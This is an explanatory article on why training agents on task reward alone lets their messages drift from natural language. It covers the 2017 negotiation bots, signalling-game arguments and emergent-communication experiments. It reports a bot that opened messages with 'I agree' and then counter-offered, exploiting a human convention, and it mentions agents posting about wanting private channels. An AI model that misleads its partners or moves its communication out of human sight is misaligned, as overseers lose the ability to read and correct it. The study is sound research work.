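# Why training agents on task reward alone does not keep them speaking natural language

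## The 2017 negotiation bots and the terms the question needs

Researchers often train AI agents that converse with people or each other in two stages. The agent first learns to imitate text that people wrote. Then it practises a task, and training adjusts it to score higher. When the score depends only on the task's outcome, the agents' messages can move away from ordinary English while the agents continue to complete the task. Researchers call this language drift. It is a problem for anyone who wants to talk with such agents or read what they write to each other. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that it also occurs in large language models when training rewards them for solving tasks that are new to them.

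A negotiation experiment from Facebook's AI research laboratory made the idea widely known. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to haggle in English over books, hats and balls. The experiment provides simple examples of most of the terms used in the subject.

### The game and the imitation model

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items. Each player also has a private set of values, so a ball may be worth three points to one and nothing to the other. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. The players exchange messages. When one signals that they have a deal, each separately records who gets what. If the records match, each player scores the value of the items received; otherwise, both score zero.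 The players may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. About 80% ended in agreement, and the average score was 6.0.

They then trained a recurrent neural network to imitate these people. Given its own item values and the dialogue so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word and samples one from those probabilities. This rule for choosing an action in a given situation is the agent's *policy*, and here each action is a word.

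Supervised training raises the probability that the policy gives to what people really wrote. The quantity it pushes down is the *cross-entropy*:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log p(human word t | everything before it)

Here N is the number of words. If the network gave the person's actual next word a probability of one quarter, that word costs log 4, or about 1.39. A word that the network predicted with certainty costs nothing. *Perplexity* is the same measure on a friendlier scale, the exponential of the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 4 means that the network was, on average, as unsure of the next human word as if it had to pick among four equally likely ones. Lower values of either mean a closer fit to human text. (Lewis and colleagues added a second term to the loss, at half weight, which taught the network to record the right deal at the end.)

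The imitation model wrote good English. In conversations with a copy of itself, 76% of its messages were sentences from the training data, and the great majority of the new ones were fluent. But it negotiated poorly because it compromised too readily. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), which reuses the training recipe, gives much the same reason for not stopping at imitation: it is a convenient place to start but does not produce the strategic moves that a negotiation needs.

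### Training on the score

For the second stage Lewis and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score instead of from examples to copy. The score was the *task reward*, meaning the points the agent took from the deal and nothing else. Their method, REINFORCE, is a *policy gradient* method: it makes the outputs that the agent happened to produce more likely in proportion to the reward they earned. After each practice conversation it compares the agent's points with a running average and spreads the difference over the words the agent produced, with less for the earlier ones:

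credit for word t = 0.95^(T − t) × (points − average points)

T is the length of the dialogue. Words with positive credit become more likely in that context and words with negative credit less likely.

Suppose an agent earns 8 points when its average has been 5. The last word gets a credit of 3, and a word twenty steps earlier gets about 1.1. These credits don't depend on which words the agent used. If it had reached the same deal in the same number of words by repeating "i i i", each position would have received the same credit as before, and the update would have made that string more likely too.

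The agent also needs a partner to practise with. In *self-play*, the partner is a copy of the same model, which makes it easy to run many practice conversations (Lewis and colleagues simulated 4,086). In *joint training*, both copies learn as they go. Lewis and colleagues tried this but then froze the partner, because updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". In its announcement of the research, Facebook described this more colourfully, saying that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating".

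Freezing the partner affects the wording indirectly. The reward formula still doesn't measure wording, but the frozen partner learned from human dialogues and cannot learn anything further, so an offer in passable English is more likely to end in two matching records than an offer in some other form. Under joint training, the listener (the agent that acts on a message) can adapt to whatever the speaker (the agent that produces it) has started to produce, which removes this pressure toward English.

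The other safeguard trained the model directly on human text. After every four reward updates, Lewis and colleagues made one supervised update on the human dialogues, using the cross-entropy loss from the first stage. This is an early version of a *supervised likelihood term*, a part of training that rewards the model for giving high probability to human-written text and so counteracts changes in its language that don't affect the task reward. The supervised updates had a higher learning rate (0.5 against 0.1), but the two kinds of gradient can differ in size, so the ratio is weak evidence of which update had the stronger effect.

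### What Lewis and colleagues measured

Two of the four agents in the results add "rollouts", a planning step with no further training. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten candidate messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the message with the best expected score. The table lists the agent's points first and its partner's second, and a conversation without a deal counts as zero.

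| Agent | Points against the supervised model | Deals reached | Points against humans | Deals reached | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 v. 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 v. 5.8 | 76.5% | 5.47 |
| Reward-trained | 7.1 v. 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 v. 5.0 | 67.3% | 5.86 |
| Supervised, with rollouts | 7.3 v. 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 v. 5.4 | 72.1% | not given |
| Reward-trained, with rollouts | 8.3 v. 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 v. 4.2 | 57.2% | not given |

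Against the model it had practised on, the reward-trained agent scored far higher than the supervised model it was trained from. Against people it scored slightly lower, 4.3 points to 4.7, because almost a third of its conversations ended without a deal. It scored higher only when counting just the deals that closed, 6.4 to 6.2. According to the paper's introduction, agents trained with reinforcement learning outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans. This is true of agreed deals, but averaged over all conversations, neither reward-trained agent reached the supervised model's 4.7.

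Lewis and colleagues attributed the lost deals to aggressive bargaining. The goal-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the supervised model than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. Reward training had adapted the agents' strategy to the supervised model they practised with. The same process can change agents' wording if the partner's interpretation of the words can also change.

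The published measures of the agents' language changed little with reward training. Perplexity on human test dialogues rose about 7%, from 5.47 to 5.86, and Lewis and colleagues caution that even this may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English. Another measure improved very slightly. When each model ranked the 2,083 distinct human messages in the test set by probability, the message the person had actually sent had an average rank of 521.8 for the supervised model and 517.6 for the reward-trained one, where lower is more human-like. Few of the people who negotiated with the agents seem to have noticed that they were not talking to a person.

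Despite the safeguards, the agent with both reward training and rollouts would open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. In the human data, such openings usually come near the end of a conversation, and the partner rarely goes on bargaining after them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned this pattern and was using it to get its offers accepted. Its sentences were still English, but "I agree" no longer signaled agreement.

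Lewis and colleagues give much less evidence for the drift itself, reporting the divergence under joint training in a single sentence. They publish no score, perplexity or transcript from a run without the safeguards, and they do not test the frozen partner and the supervised updates separately. In the paper, the most famous example of language drift is therefore a remark about a problem the researchers met while getting their system to work. There is little reason to doubt the remark, but we cannot tell from it how far or how quickly the messages drifted, or whether the agents bargained any better afterward.

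### The transcript and the headlines

The garbled exchange most people associate with the experiment reached the public through the press. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), a reprint of an article by Adrienne LaFrance in The Atlantic, gives twelve messages between two agents labelled Bob and Alice. Bob opens with "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. Alice replies "balls have zero to me to me to me" and repeats the last two words to the end of the line. Her later messages are almost identical, with "a ball" or "0" sometimes replacing "zero", and Bob's differ mainly in how many times he says "i". A spokesperson for the laboratory told LaFrance that such conversations sometimes still ended in successful negotiations.

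Several writers offered translations of the agents' messages, but these do not establish that the agents had a working code, in the sense of a mapping from meanings to messages. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, renders one of Bob's lines as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. In Quartz's account, a string such as "iii" might stand for "want" or "orange". These readings do not agree, and neither article points to a test of them. Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's co-authors, gave the example of an agent saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, but he seems to have meant it as an illustration of how a shorthand could work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language* also quotes his warning that "there aren't bilingual speakers of AI and human languages."

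In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, the linguist Mark Liberman compared the exchange to the repetitive output that Google Translate gave at the time for nonsensical input. He thought it unclear whether the system had anything like the word, phrase and sentence structure of a human language. The successful deals do not show whether the messages conveyed offers, because a deal requires only that the two final records match. They could match because the number of i's conveyed an offer, or because both agents had fallen into a habitual way of splitting the pool, which they could both see. Distinguishing these explanations would require altering the messages and checking whether the deals changed, and nobody published such a test on these agents.

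The researchers gave consistent accounts of the cause. Batra told the magazine Fast Co. Design that "there was no reward to sticking to English language" (quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes). Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes that the agents were first trained in English, but that some early experiments then rewarded them only for achieving their goal. After thousands of conversations, they were using words in ways that people would not. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) says instead that the team found and fixed a software bug. That does not fit Lewis's account, in which the training worked as specified and the researchers then changed the reward.

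According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, Facebook made its announcement on 14 June 2017, and Fast Co. Design published an article with two lines of the exchange on 14 July. From 30 July to 1 August, a run of outlets reported that Facebook had shut its system down. Many Indian outlets took the story from one news agency. The agency had taken it from Tech Times, which got it from another website. The Hindu carried an agency version on 1 August, and its readers' editor later used the episode as an example of a dystopian story without a basis in fact. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team did stop the particular experiments in which the agents had moved away from English. Gizmodo quotes Lewis as explaining that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people".

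Language drift, in the sense that matters here, happens during training on a reward. The 2017 agents changed how they used words because reinforcement learning was updating them. In early 2026 the press again wrote of secret languages, after some agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted about wanting private channels. Kahn points out that the resemblance is superficial. The Moltbook agents were no longer learning, and their posts most likely echoed science fiction and human forum chatter in their training data. Batra suspects that the data also included coverage of his own 2017 experiment.

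### The argument

Together, the researchers' comments to reporters form an argument. Batra said that the bots got no reward for using English. Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal* quotes a Facebook researcher whom it calls Mike Lee, evidently Lewis. He said that the bots begin with human language because their first training makes them imitate people, and that after that there is "no particular reason" why it should be the best way for two bots to communicate. Ryan Lowe, then a research intern at OpenAI, made the general point to The Register, saying, "Natural language does not emerge naturally." The argument has four premises.

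1. The task reward scores the outcome and takes no account of the wording.
2. Many codes earn the full reward, and English is only one of them.
3. Training on the reward does not favour English among those codes.
4. Starting from English does not hold the agents there.

The conclusion is that agents trained on task reward alone need not go on speaking natural language.

In the negotiation game, the first premise is true by definition, because the credit formula includes only points, not words. The claim about many codes rests more on logic than on experiment, since every deal would come out the same if speaker and listener both swapped "hat" and "ball" throughout. The remaining two premises concern what learning does in practice, and the only evidence for them from the 2017 work is the sentence about joint training and the researchers' recollections. Other outcomes are also possible. *Efficacy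 of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) trained language models by self-play on a modified version of the same game, in which a player's reward could also depend on the other player's points, and found that the dialogues became less diverse. Less diverse messages are not necessarily harder for a person to understand.

The premises do not imply that the agents must abandon English. Training may do little to change the wording of an agent that already bargains well in English, and a run may end before the wording has changed much. Many journalists in 2017 wrote as if such agents naturally arrive at a private language, and some added that it was more efficient, though Lewis and colleagues published no measurement of this. The argument requires only that leaving English does not reduce the agents' reward, whether or not the new language is more efficient. A single run that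 stays in English therefore does not refute it. Refuting it would require finding something in the reward or the learning procedure that reliably keeps the agents' messages in English.

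## Why a task reward cannot tell English from another code

The negotiating agents could swap "hat" and "ball" without losing a point, which is an instance of a more general idea from philosophy. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis (not the Mike Lewis of the negotiation paper) asked how words can have their meanings by convention when nobody ever met to agree on them. He treated language as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more than one combination of choices would work. For example, drivers on a two-lane road need to keep to the same side, but it matters little which. Similarly, a Welsh speaker uses Welsh because the neighbours understand it. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), this is arguably still the standard view in philosophy, and it extends to a single person, whose past and future selves can share a convention.

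### The signalling game

In Lewis's model of communication, a speaker sees which of several meanings holds and sends a signal. A listener sees only the signal and chooses an act. Exactly one act fits each meaning, and both players earn 1 if the listener chooses it and 0 otherwise. Skyrms (2008) stresses in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* that the signals have no meaning of their own at the start.

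Write s for the speaker's rule, which turns a meaning into a signal, and r for the listener's rule, which turns a signal into an act. If each act carries the name of the meaning it fits, a round succeeds when r(s(m)) = m, and the average reward is

R(s, r) = Σ p(m) × [r(s(m)) = m]

Here p(m) is how often the meaning m comes up, and the bracket equals 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The signal appears in this formula only as a link between the meaning and the act.

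Now take any permutation π of the signals, meaning any reshuffling that sends each signal to exactly one signal. Let the speaker apply π to whatever it would have sent, and let the listener undo π before reading:

s′(m) = π(s(m)) and r′(x) = r(π⁻¹(x))

Then r′(s′(m)) = r(π⁻¹(π(s(m)))) = r(s(m)). The listener performs the same act as before for every meaning, so the reward is the same in every round. For example, the speaker could say "hat" for books, "ball" for hats and "book" for balls, with a listener who reads the words accordingly. The argument also applies to a bad code, whose relabelled versions are exactly as bad.

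Both players have to adopt the rotated words. If only the speaker does, the listener gets every item wrong and the reward falls from 1 to 0.

### How many perfect codes there are

*Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger, 2007) notes that a speaker's rule can form part of a perfect code exactly when no two meanings share a signal. With n meanings and k signals, the speaker has k choices of signal for the first meaning, k − 1 for the second, and so on, which gives k!/(k − n)! perfect codes.

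| Meanings | Signals available | Perfect codes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 |
| 10 | 10 | 10! = 3,628,800 |
| 10 | every seven-word string from a 1,000-word vocabulary | about 10^210 |

The figure of 60 leaves out the listener's possible responses to the two of the five signals that the speaker never sends. The listener may respond to each of those in any of three ways, so 540 pairs of rules earn the full reward. A speaker that alternates between two signals for the same meaning also earns the full reward, as long as the listener interprets both the same way.

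The last row shows the scale for agents that write in words. A vocabulary of V words allows V^L messages of length L. With a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10^21 possible messages of seven words, which is roughly the length of one turn in the 2017 negotiation data. If each of the ten meanings has a million acceptable English wordings, a generous estimate, then about 10^60 of the perfect codes use English for every meaning, or roughly one in 10^150.

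The count shows how little the reward narrows the choice of code, which is enough for the premise about many codes. The fraction is not the probability that agents will leave English, because a network that has learned from human text does not pick its code at random from the full list.

### What the reward offers an optimiser

*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a standard model of learning from this reward that uses urns. The speaker has an urn for each meaning, which starts with one ball for each signal. The listener has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and sends the signal or performs the act it represents. After a success, each puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. Early successes happen by luck, but the added balls make the same choices more likely next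 time, and one code gradually crowds out the others.

This procedure treats all signals alike, so a run is as likely to end in one perfect code as in any relabelled version of it. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) cites and builds on a proof that these learners always reach a perfect code when there are two meanings and two signals. Each of the two possible codes then has a probability of one half. With three signals, if they happen to be the words "book", "hat" and "ball", a run that reaches a perfect code has a one in six chance of using them as English does.

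Skyrms calls the difficulty of choosing among identical options the "curse of symmetry". David Lewis relied partly on precedent to overcome it, since people repeat what worked before when they expect others to do the same. Agents that first learn to imitate human text start with such a precedent, but the reward does not encode it.

How likely agents are to keep the English they start with depends on how the reward changes between one code and another. Suppose there are two meanings and two signals, and each player independently follows the English code with probability x and the swapped code otherwise. They succeed when they use the same code, which happens with probability x² + (1 − x)². This is 1 when both always use the same code and falls to 0.5 when x is one half. Each code is also a *strict equilibrium*, which means that a player who changes its rule alone does strictly worse. In *On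 the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) found in experiments that standard learning algorithms, including the widely used policy-gradient method PPO, reliably settle on strict equilibria. They also proved, for some of these algorithms but not for PPO, that a learner will converge to a strict equilibrium in which every signal is in use if it starts close enough. If English were an equilibrium of this kind, agents that started there would tend to stay.

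Their games have exactly as many signals as meanings, however, and spare signals remove the drop in reward between codes. Suppose the agents never use the string "zib". The listener can start responding to "zib" as it does to "hat" without losing reward, because the speaker never sends "zib". The speaker can then use "zib" for hats, at first sometimes and later always, and still succeed in every round. Now "hat" is spare, and the listener's response to it can change too. By repeating such steps, the agents could move from English to any other perfect code without losing reward. Whatever a listener does on hearing a spare signal is the right act for some meaning, so the speaker could use the signal for that meaning without losing reward. No perfect code is therefore strict when there are more signals than meanings. Almost all of the 10^21 possible messages are spare.

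Agents earn the same task reward for using English as for using any other code that works equally well, so the reward neither moves them away from English nor keeps them using it. Whether their language changes depends on other features of the training.

### Codes that convey too little

Agents can also settle on a code that fails to convey everything the task requires. *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of Skyrms's book *Signals*, gives an example with three equally common meanings. The speaker sends signal 1 for both of the first two meanings and either signal 2 or signal 3 for the third. The listener interprets signals 2 and 3 correctly, but guesses between the first two meanings when it hears signal 1. The pair succeeds two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third without communication and every time with a perfect code. Neither player can do better by changing alone,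 because separating the first two meanings doesn't help the speaker until the listener responds to the difference.

In this chapter, Skyrms retracts his 1996 claim that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty". Kevin Zollman simulated evolution in the three-meaning game, with rules that earn more reward spreading through a population. The simulations ended in partial codes, in which several meanings share a signal while another meaning has several signals, 4.7% of the time and in perfect codes otherwise. Hu and colleagues proved that partial codes also emerge with positive probability in urn learning, for any number of meanings and signals. One of their examples achieves 80% of the best possible payoff.

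A code is less likely to develop when some meanings are much more common than others. If one of two meanings comes up 90% of the time, a listener that ignores the speaker and always performs the act for the common meaning already earns an average reward of 0.9. A perfect code would add only 0.1, and populations sometimes never develop one. Random mutation makes a code more likely. When Skyrms added mutation at a rate of 1% or 0.1% to his simulations of the three-meaning game, the populations always reached a perfect code, apart from the mutants. In the two-meaning game, a small mutation rate that is equal for speakers and listeners guarantees a signalling code only if the common meaning's probability is below about 0.78.

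Agents lose points by using a partial code, so more exploration or a better algorithm can correct it. Optimising the reward better will not correct a relabelled code, because the agents would gain no points from the correction.

So far the speaker and listener have wanted the same thing. Negotiators want partly different things. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* gives two more examples: job applicants and employers, and hungry chicks and their parents. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such cases in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model of *cheap talk*, messages carry no direct penalty and commit nobody to anything. Suppose the speaker knows a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an act equal to that number, while the speaker wants an act higher by a fixed amount b. Each one's loss is the square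 of the distance between the chosen act and the act it wants. Exact reports cannot last, because the speaker would overstate the number and the listener would learn to discount the reports.

Vague reports can last. The speaker divides the range into intervals and says only which one holds the number, and the listener picks the middle of that interval. At each boundary the speaker must be indifferent between the two messages, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.05, the lengths can be about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. Four intervals would not fit, because even if the lowest had zero length, the others would total 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. Once b reaches 0.25, the speaker can convey nothing. For any b, there is also an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message.

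The conflict of interest between bargaining agents limits how many distinctions their messages can carry. It doesn't affect which words carry them, because the choice of words doesn't directly change the reward. Agents bargaining over hats can therefore be as vague in another code as they are in English.

### What makes a goal narrow

Even a code that earns the full reward may leave out most of what English would express. Animals and machines often communicate this way by design, and Skyrms counts filtering, the discarding of irrelevant information, among the basic functions of a signalling system. A goal is *narrow* here if it requires few distinctions. If the same act is best for two meanings, a code can use one signal for both without losing reward.

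For example, two agents can divide one book, two hats and three balls in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 ways. A proposal has to identify one of the 24, and the agents need some way to accept or refuse it. They can earn the reward without doing other things that English speakers often do in passing, such as saying why they want the hats, marking a sentence as a question or distinguishing a polite refusal from a rude one.

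A narrower task has more optimal codes. Suppose there are six signals and six meanings, grouped in three pairs, and both meanings in a pair call for the same act. Given a suitable listener, the speaker earns the full reward as long as it never uses the same signal for meanings from different pairs. There are 4,080 ways to assign signals to meanings under this condition, and only 720 of them give each meaning its own signal. The other 3,360 lose distinctions that a person reading the messages might care about, and even a perfect translation would not recover them.

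### Costs, new meanings and English listeners

In practice, sending messages uses resources, tasks include situations the agents have not met before, and some listeners already know English. Any of these could make one code earn more reward than another, though to different degrees.

Skyrms considers a game with two meanings and two signals in which the speaker loses 0.3 for using signal 1 for the second meaning or signal 2 for the first. The other two pairings carry no penalty. One perfect code therefore avoids the penalty entirely, while the swapped code incurs it in every round, so there is a single best code. The swapped code is still a strict equilibrium, and it attracts populations that start near it. A speaker that alone switches to the unpenalized signal avoids losing 0.3 but gets the wrong act, which loses it 1. By the same arithmetic, the swapped code stays stable until the penalty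 reaches 1, the entire value of succeeding.

Sahitaj and colleagues study games with a similarly strong condition. The speaker's worst outcome after sending the truthful signal must be better than its best outcome after sending any other. With a further condition on the listener's payoffs, only one equilibrium remains. A designer could break the symmetry in favour of English by penalising every departure from it this heavily, but the reward would then depend on the wording, which the argument's first premise rules out.

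Ordinary penalties on messages depend on length and do not favour English. Suppose each message must have at least one word and each word lowers the reward by the same small amount. With ten meanings and 1,000 words, the best codes use a different single word for each meaning. There are about 10^30 of these codes, far fewer than the 10^210 that are optimal without the penalty, but none contains a full English sentence.

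A more promising objection is that agents need to handle new meanings. English is *compositional*: the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Someone who has learned "red dress" and "blue suit" can understand "red suit" the first time they hear it. A code that gives each outfit an arbitrary string doesn't allow this, so a reward that covers unfamiliar combinations ought to favour compositional codes.

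Requiring a code to work for new combinations rules out most codes, but it doesn't distinguish English from a version of English with its words swapped. With ten colours, ten garments and messages of two symbols drawn from a set of ten, there are 100!, or about 10^158, perfect codes for the 100 outfits. If one position has to stand for colour and the other for garment, only 2 × 10! × 10!, or about 2.6 × 10^13, remain. English words in English order give one of these. Exchanging "red" and "blue" everywhere gives another that handles new combinations equally well, as does any other permutation of the English vocabulary.

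Learners may not be under even this much pressure. Freeborn points out that in standard signalling models, even when messages are compositional, the listener learns a response to each complete message rather than to its parts. If it loses the information in one part, it also loses the information in the other. Human participants in comparable experiments reuse the parts. Freeborn gets artificial listeners to do the same by having them learn from each part separately, so the improvement in his models comes from changing how the listener learns while the reward stays the same.

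The relabelling argument fails if the listener already knows English and its rule r is fixed, because the argument needs the listener to undo the permutation. With three meanings and three signals, only one of the six one-to-one speaker's rules then succeeds. A fixed listener therefore favours English without any direct score for wording, and the 2017 experiment used this effect by freezing the partner. David Lewis makes the related point that people want to use the language their neighbours have been using because that is the one their neighbours will understand.

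The listener protects English only against messages it cannot understand. A network that responds correctly to "I want the two hats" may respond just as well to "hats hats me", and then both earn the full reward. The protection also lasts only while the listener stays fixed. Under joint training, r can change along with s, and the listener's knowledge of English becomes another starting point. Adding more learners does not necessarily restore a common language. In *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022), simulated agents could choose their partners as well as their signals. Some groups solved the communication problem by sticking to partners whose signals suited them, without converging on a shared code.

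## What agents invent when they start with no language

Urn learners treat all signals alike, but neural networks may learn some codes more easily than others. If they learned human-like codes most easily, training on a task could produce something like human language even though the reward doesn't favor it. Researchers can test this with agents that start from random weights and have never seen human text. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and use small recurrent networks. They show what kind of code agents develop from task reward alone, but not whether agents that already speak English would keep it.

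### Two bots and 64 objects

In a simpler experiment from the same year as the negotiation bots, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, had two bots exchange symbols about 64 objects. Each object, such as a green dotted square, is a different combination of one of four colours, one of four styles and one of four shapes. The answering bot sees the object. The questioning bot doesn't, but it knows which two attributes it has to report, such as colour and shape. It asks two one-symbol questions, gets a one-symbol reply after each, and then guesses the two values. Both bots earn 1 if both values are right and lose 10 otherwise.

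A policy gradient updates both bots, so they train jointly. Kottur and colleagues trained the bots on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. In each of three settings, the bots reached 100% on the training objects.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answering bot's memory | Both values right, unseen objects | At least one right, unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
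| 3 | 12 | kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | erased after each turn | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each bot had 64 symbols, the answering bot mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together to name the whole object. There were 4,096 possible pairs of replies, more than the bot needed, and both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle. The bots had no agreed names for objects that were missing from training, and they did badly on them.

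The second setting has one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each value, but the bots didn't use the symbols as names for individual attributes and values. The questioning bot used its first symbol to indicate the pair of attributes, and its second symbol followed no consistent pattern. The answering bot then had to identify one of 16 combinations of values, and it gave each combination an arbitrary pair of replies that had meaning only together.

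In the third setting, the symbols finally had meanings of their own. One question symbol stood for shape, another for colour and the third for style. When the question was about colour, the reply "1" always meant blue.

The test scores match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, the total that 13 unseen objects and six tasks would give. With so few questions, the ten-answer gain from the first setting to the second could be due to chance. The improvement in the third setting is much less likely to be.

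The restrictions in the third setting leave few possible codes. Without memory, the answering bot treats a repeated question about the same object exactly as it did the first time, so asking one question twice can distinguish only four cases. The questioning bot needs to distinguish 16, so it has to ask two different questions. Suppose it always asks the same two for a given pair of attributes. Each pair of attributes then needs its own pair of questions, because if two pairs of attributes shared the same questions, the 16 possible pairs of replies would have to distinguish all 64 objects. Three question symbols make three pairs of questions, one for each of the three pairs of attributes.

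The bots therefore use each question for two pairs of attributes, say colour with shape and shape with style. For colour and shape, they need all 16 pairs of replies to cover the 16 combinations, so the reply to the shared question cannot also vary with style. For shape and style, it cannot vary with colour for the same reason, so it can depend only on shape. Under these conditions, the bots can earn the full reward on all 64 objects only with consistent word meanings.

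Kottur and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the memory together, but the smaller vocabulary alone would not have forced this result. A bot with a memory could still have matched the 16 pairs of replies to the 16 combinations in any order, which gives about 2 × 10^13 possible codes for each pair of attributes. The task reward was the same in all three settings, and the researchers got a compositional code by removing the bots' means of using any other kind.

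Even that code is quite different from English. It has only four answer symbols for 12 values, so "1" means blue in reply to one question and triangle in reply to another. The bots could also have assigned symbols to the three questions, and to the four replies to each, in 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 equally good ways.

### Long messages for common meanings

People tend to use short words for the things they mention most, which linguists call Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether neural networks would do the same. Their speaker receives one of 1,000 meanings and sends a string of up to 30 symbols, from which the listener has to identify the meaning. As with words in a human language, a few meanings come up very often and most are rare. The most common meaning comes up in 13% of rounds, a thousand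 times as often as the rarest.

The researchers analysed only runs with over 99% accuracy, about half of all runs in the configurations they kept. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, close in size to those of the human languages they studied, the agents' messages averaged 29.40 symbols, weighted by how often each meaning came up. The same average for the 1,000 most frequent English words is 3.68 letters. The shortest possible code would average 2.29 symbols, and even random typing would average 21.30.

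The most common meanings also got the longest messages with alphabets of 5, 10 and 40 symbols, the reverse of the pattern in human language. With 1,000 symbols, nearly every message was close to the maximum length, and length had no clear relation to frequency. Many messages consisted largely of one repeated symbol. Bob and Alice's lines were similarly repetitive, but the two systems are too different to conclude much from the similarity.

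To find the cause, Chaabouni and colleagues looked at networks before any training. Untrained speakers produced messages no longer than random typing would. The researchers also fed various codes to untrained listeners and measured how far apart the messages fell in the listeners' internal representations. The messages that trained speakers had developed were further apart than human words or the shortest possible code. Long messages were easier for a listener to tell apart, and the speaker gained nothing by being brief.

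Adding a penalty of 0.5 for each symbol cut the average message length to 7.22 symbols, and the agents then used shorter messages for common meanings. Fewer runs succeeded with the penalty, and fewer still when the researchers raised it.

The result is relevant to the premise that training does not favour English among equally good codes, because training here favoured codes that were less like human language than chance would have produced. This tendency may be specific to the type of recurrent network that Chaabouni and colleagues used. They left transformers, the design behind today's language models, to later work.

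### Signals that work on random noise

Agents can also use a signal consistently even when it stands for nothing that people have a word for. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated an earlier experiment in which a speaker and a listener see the same two photographs, always of different kinds of things. The speaker knows which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, and the listener picks a photograph. The photographs cover 463 concepts, such as beavers and bayonets. The agents receive each photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers produced by an existing image-recognition network.

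The symbols agents invent need not stand for kinds of object, or for broad classes such as animals. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similarly each agent represented different images, then correlated these similarities between the two agents and between each agent and the original input. In the 96 of 100 runs that succeeded, the agents' similarities correlated almost perfectly with each other (0.98) but only weakly with those in the input (0.33). Two pictures of avocados that were similar in the input (0.82) became dissimilar for the speaker (−0.27), while a cabin in a field and a telephone became nearly identical (0.94).

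Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave the trained agents pairs of random noise. The agents picked the target 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For over 99% of noise pairs, the speaker's most likely symbol changed when the other item became the target. The symbols seem to have marked some difference between the two inputs, which the researchers conjecture was a low-level property of the images.

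A harder version of the game shows the speaker one beaver and the listener a different one, which should encourage the agents to invent a symbol for beavers. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. The best agents scored 83% on new photographs and 87% on noise. Their code therefore didn't need recognisable objects, though the agents may still have used them when they were present. To reach 83% on photographs, they must have relied on something that two pictures of the same kind of object share, even if it was only a typical colour or texture.

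*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) calls the original finding unsurprising, since agents can easily win by computing a short fingerprint from the pixels. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that, because the image features were fixed in advance, such experiments show how signals relate to the input the agents receive, but not how communicating might change what they see.

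### Experiments that found language-like structure

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) got more encouraging results in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, which placed agents in a simulated two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. One agent might have the private goal of getting another to go to the green landmark, and it had to communicate this with a vocabulary of up to 20 abstract symbols. The agents came to use separate symbols for actions, landmarks and each other, and combined these into messages. A typical message was "GOTO, GREEN", though the English labels are the researchers' own. The action tended to come first, apparently because the listener could then set off before hearing the destination.

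The agents earned much more reward in test environments with these messages (−0.392) than without them (−0.920). But Mordatch and Abbeel had added several pressures to the task. They penalized agents for speaking and gave them extra reward when others could predict their goals, which encourages clear messages. They also varied the environments a good deal. When an environment had only one landmark, no symbol for it appeared.

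They attribute the compositional structure partly to one further reward, for using symbols that were already popular:

reward for using symbol k = log(n_k / (α + n − 1))

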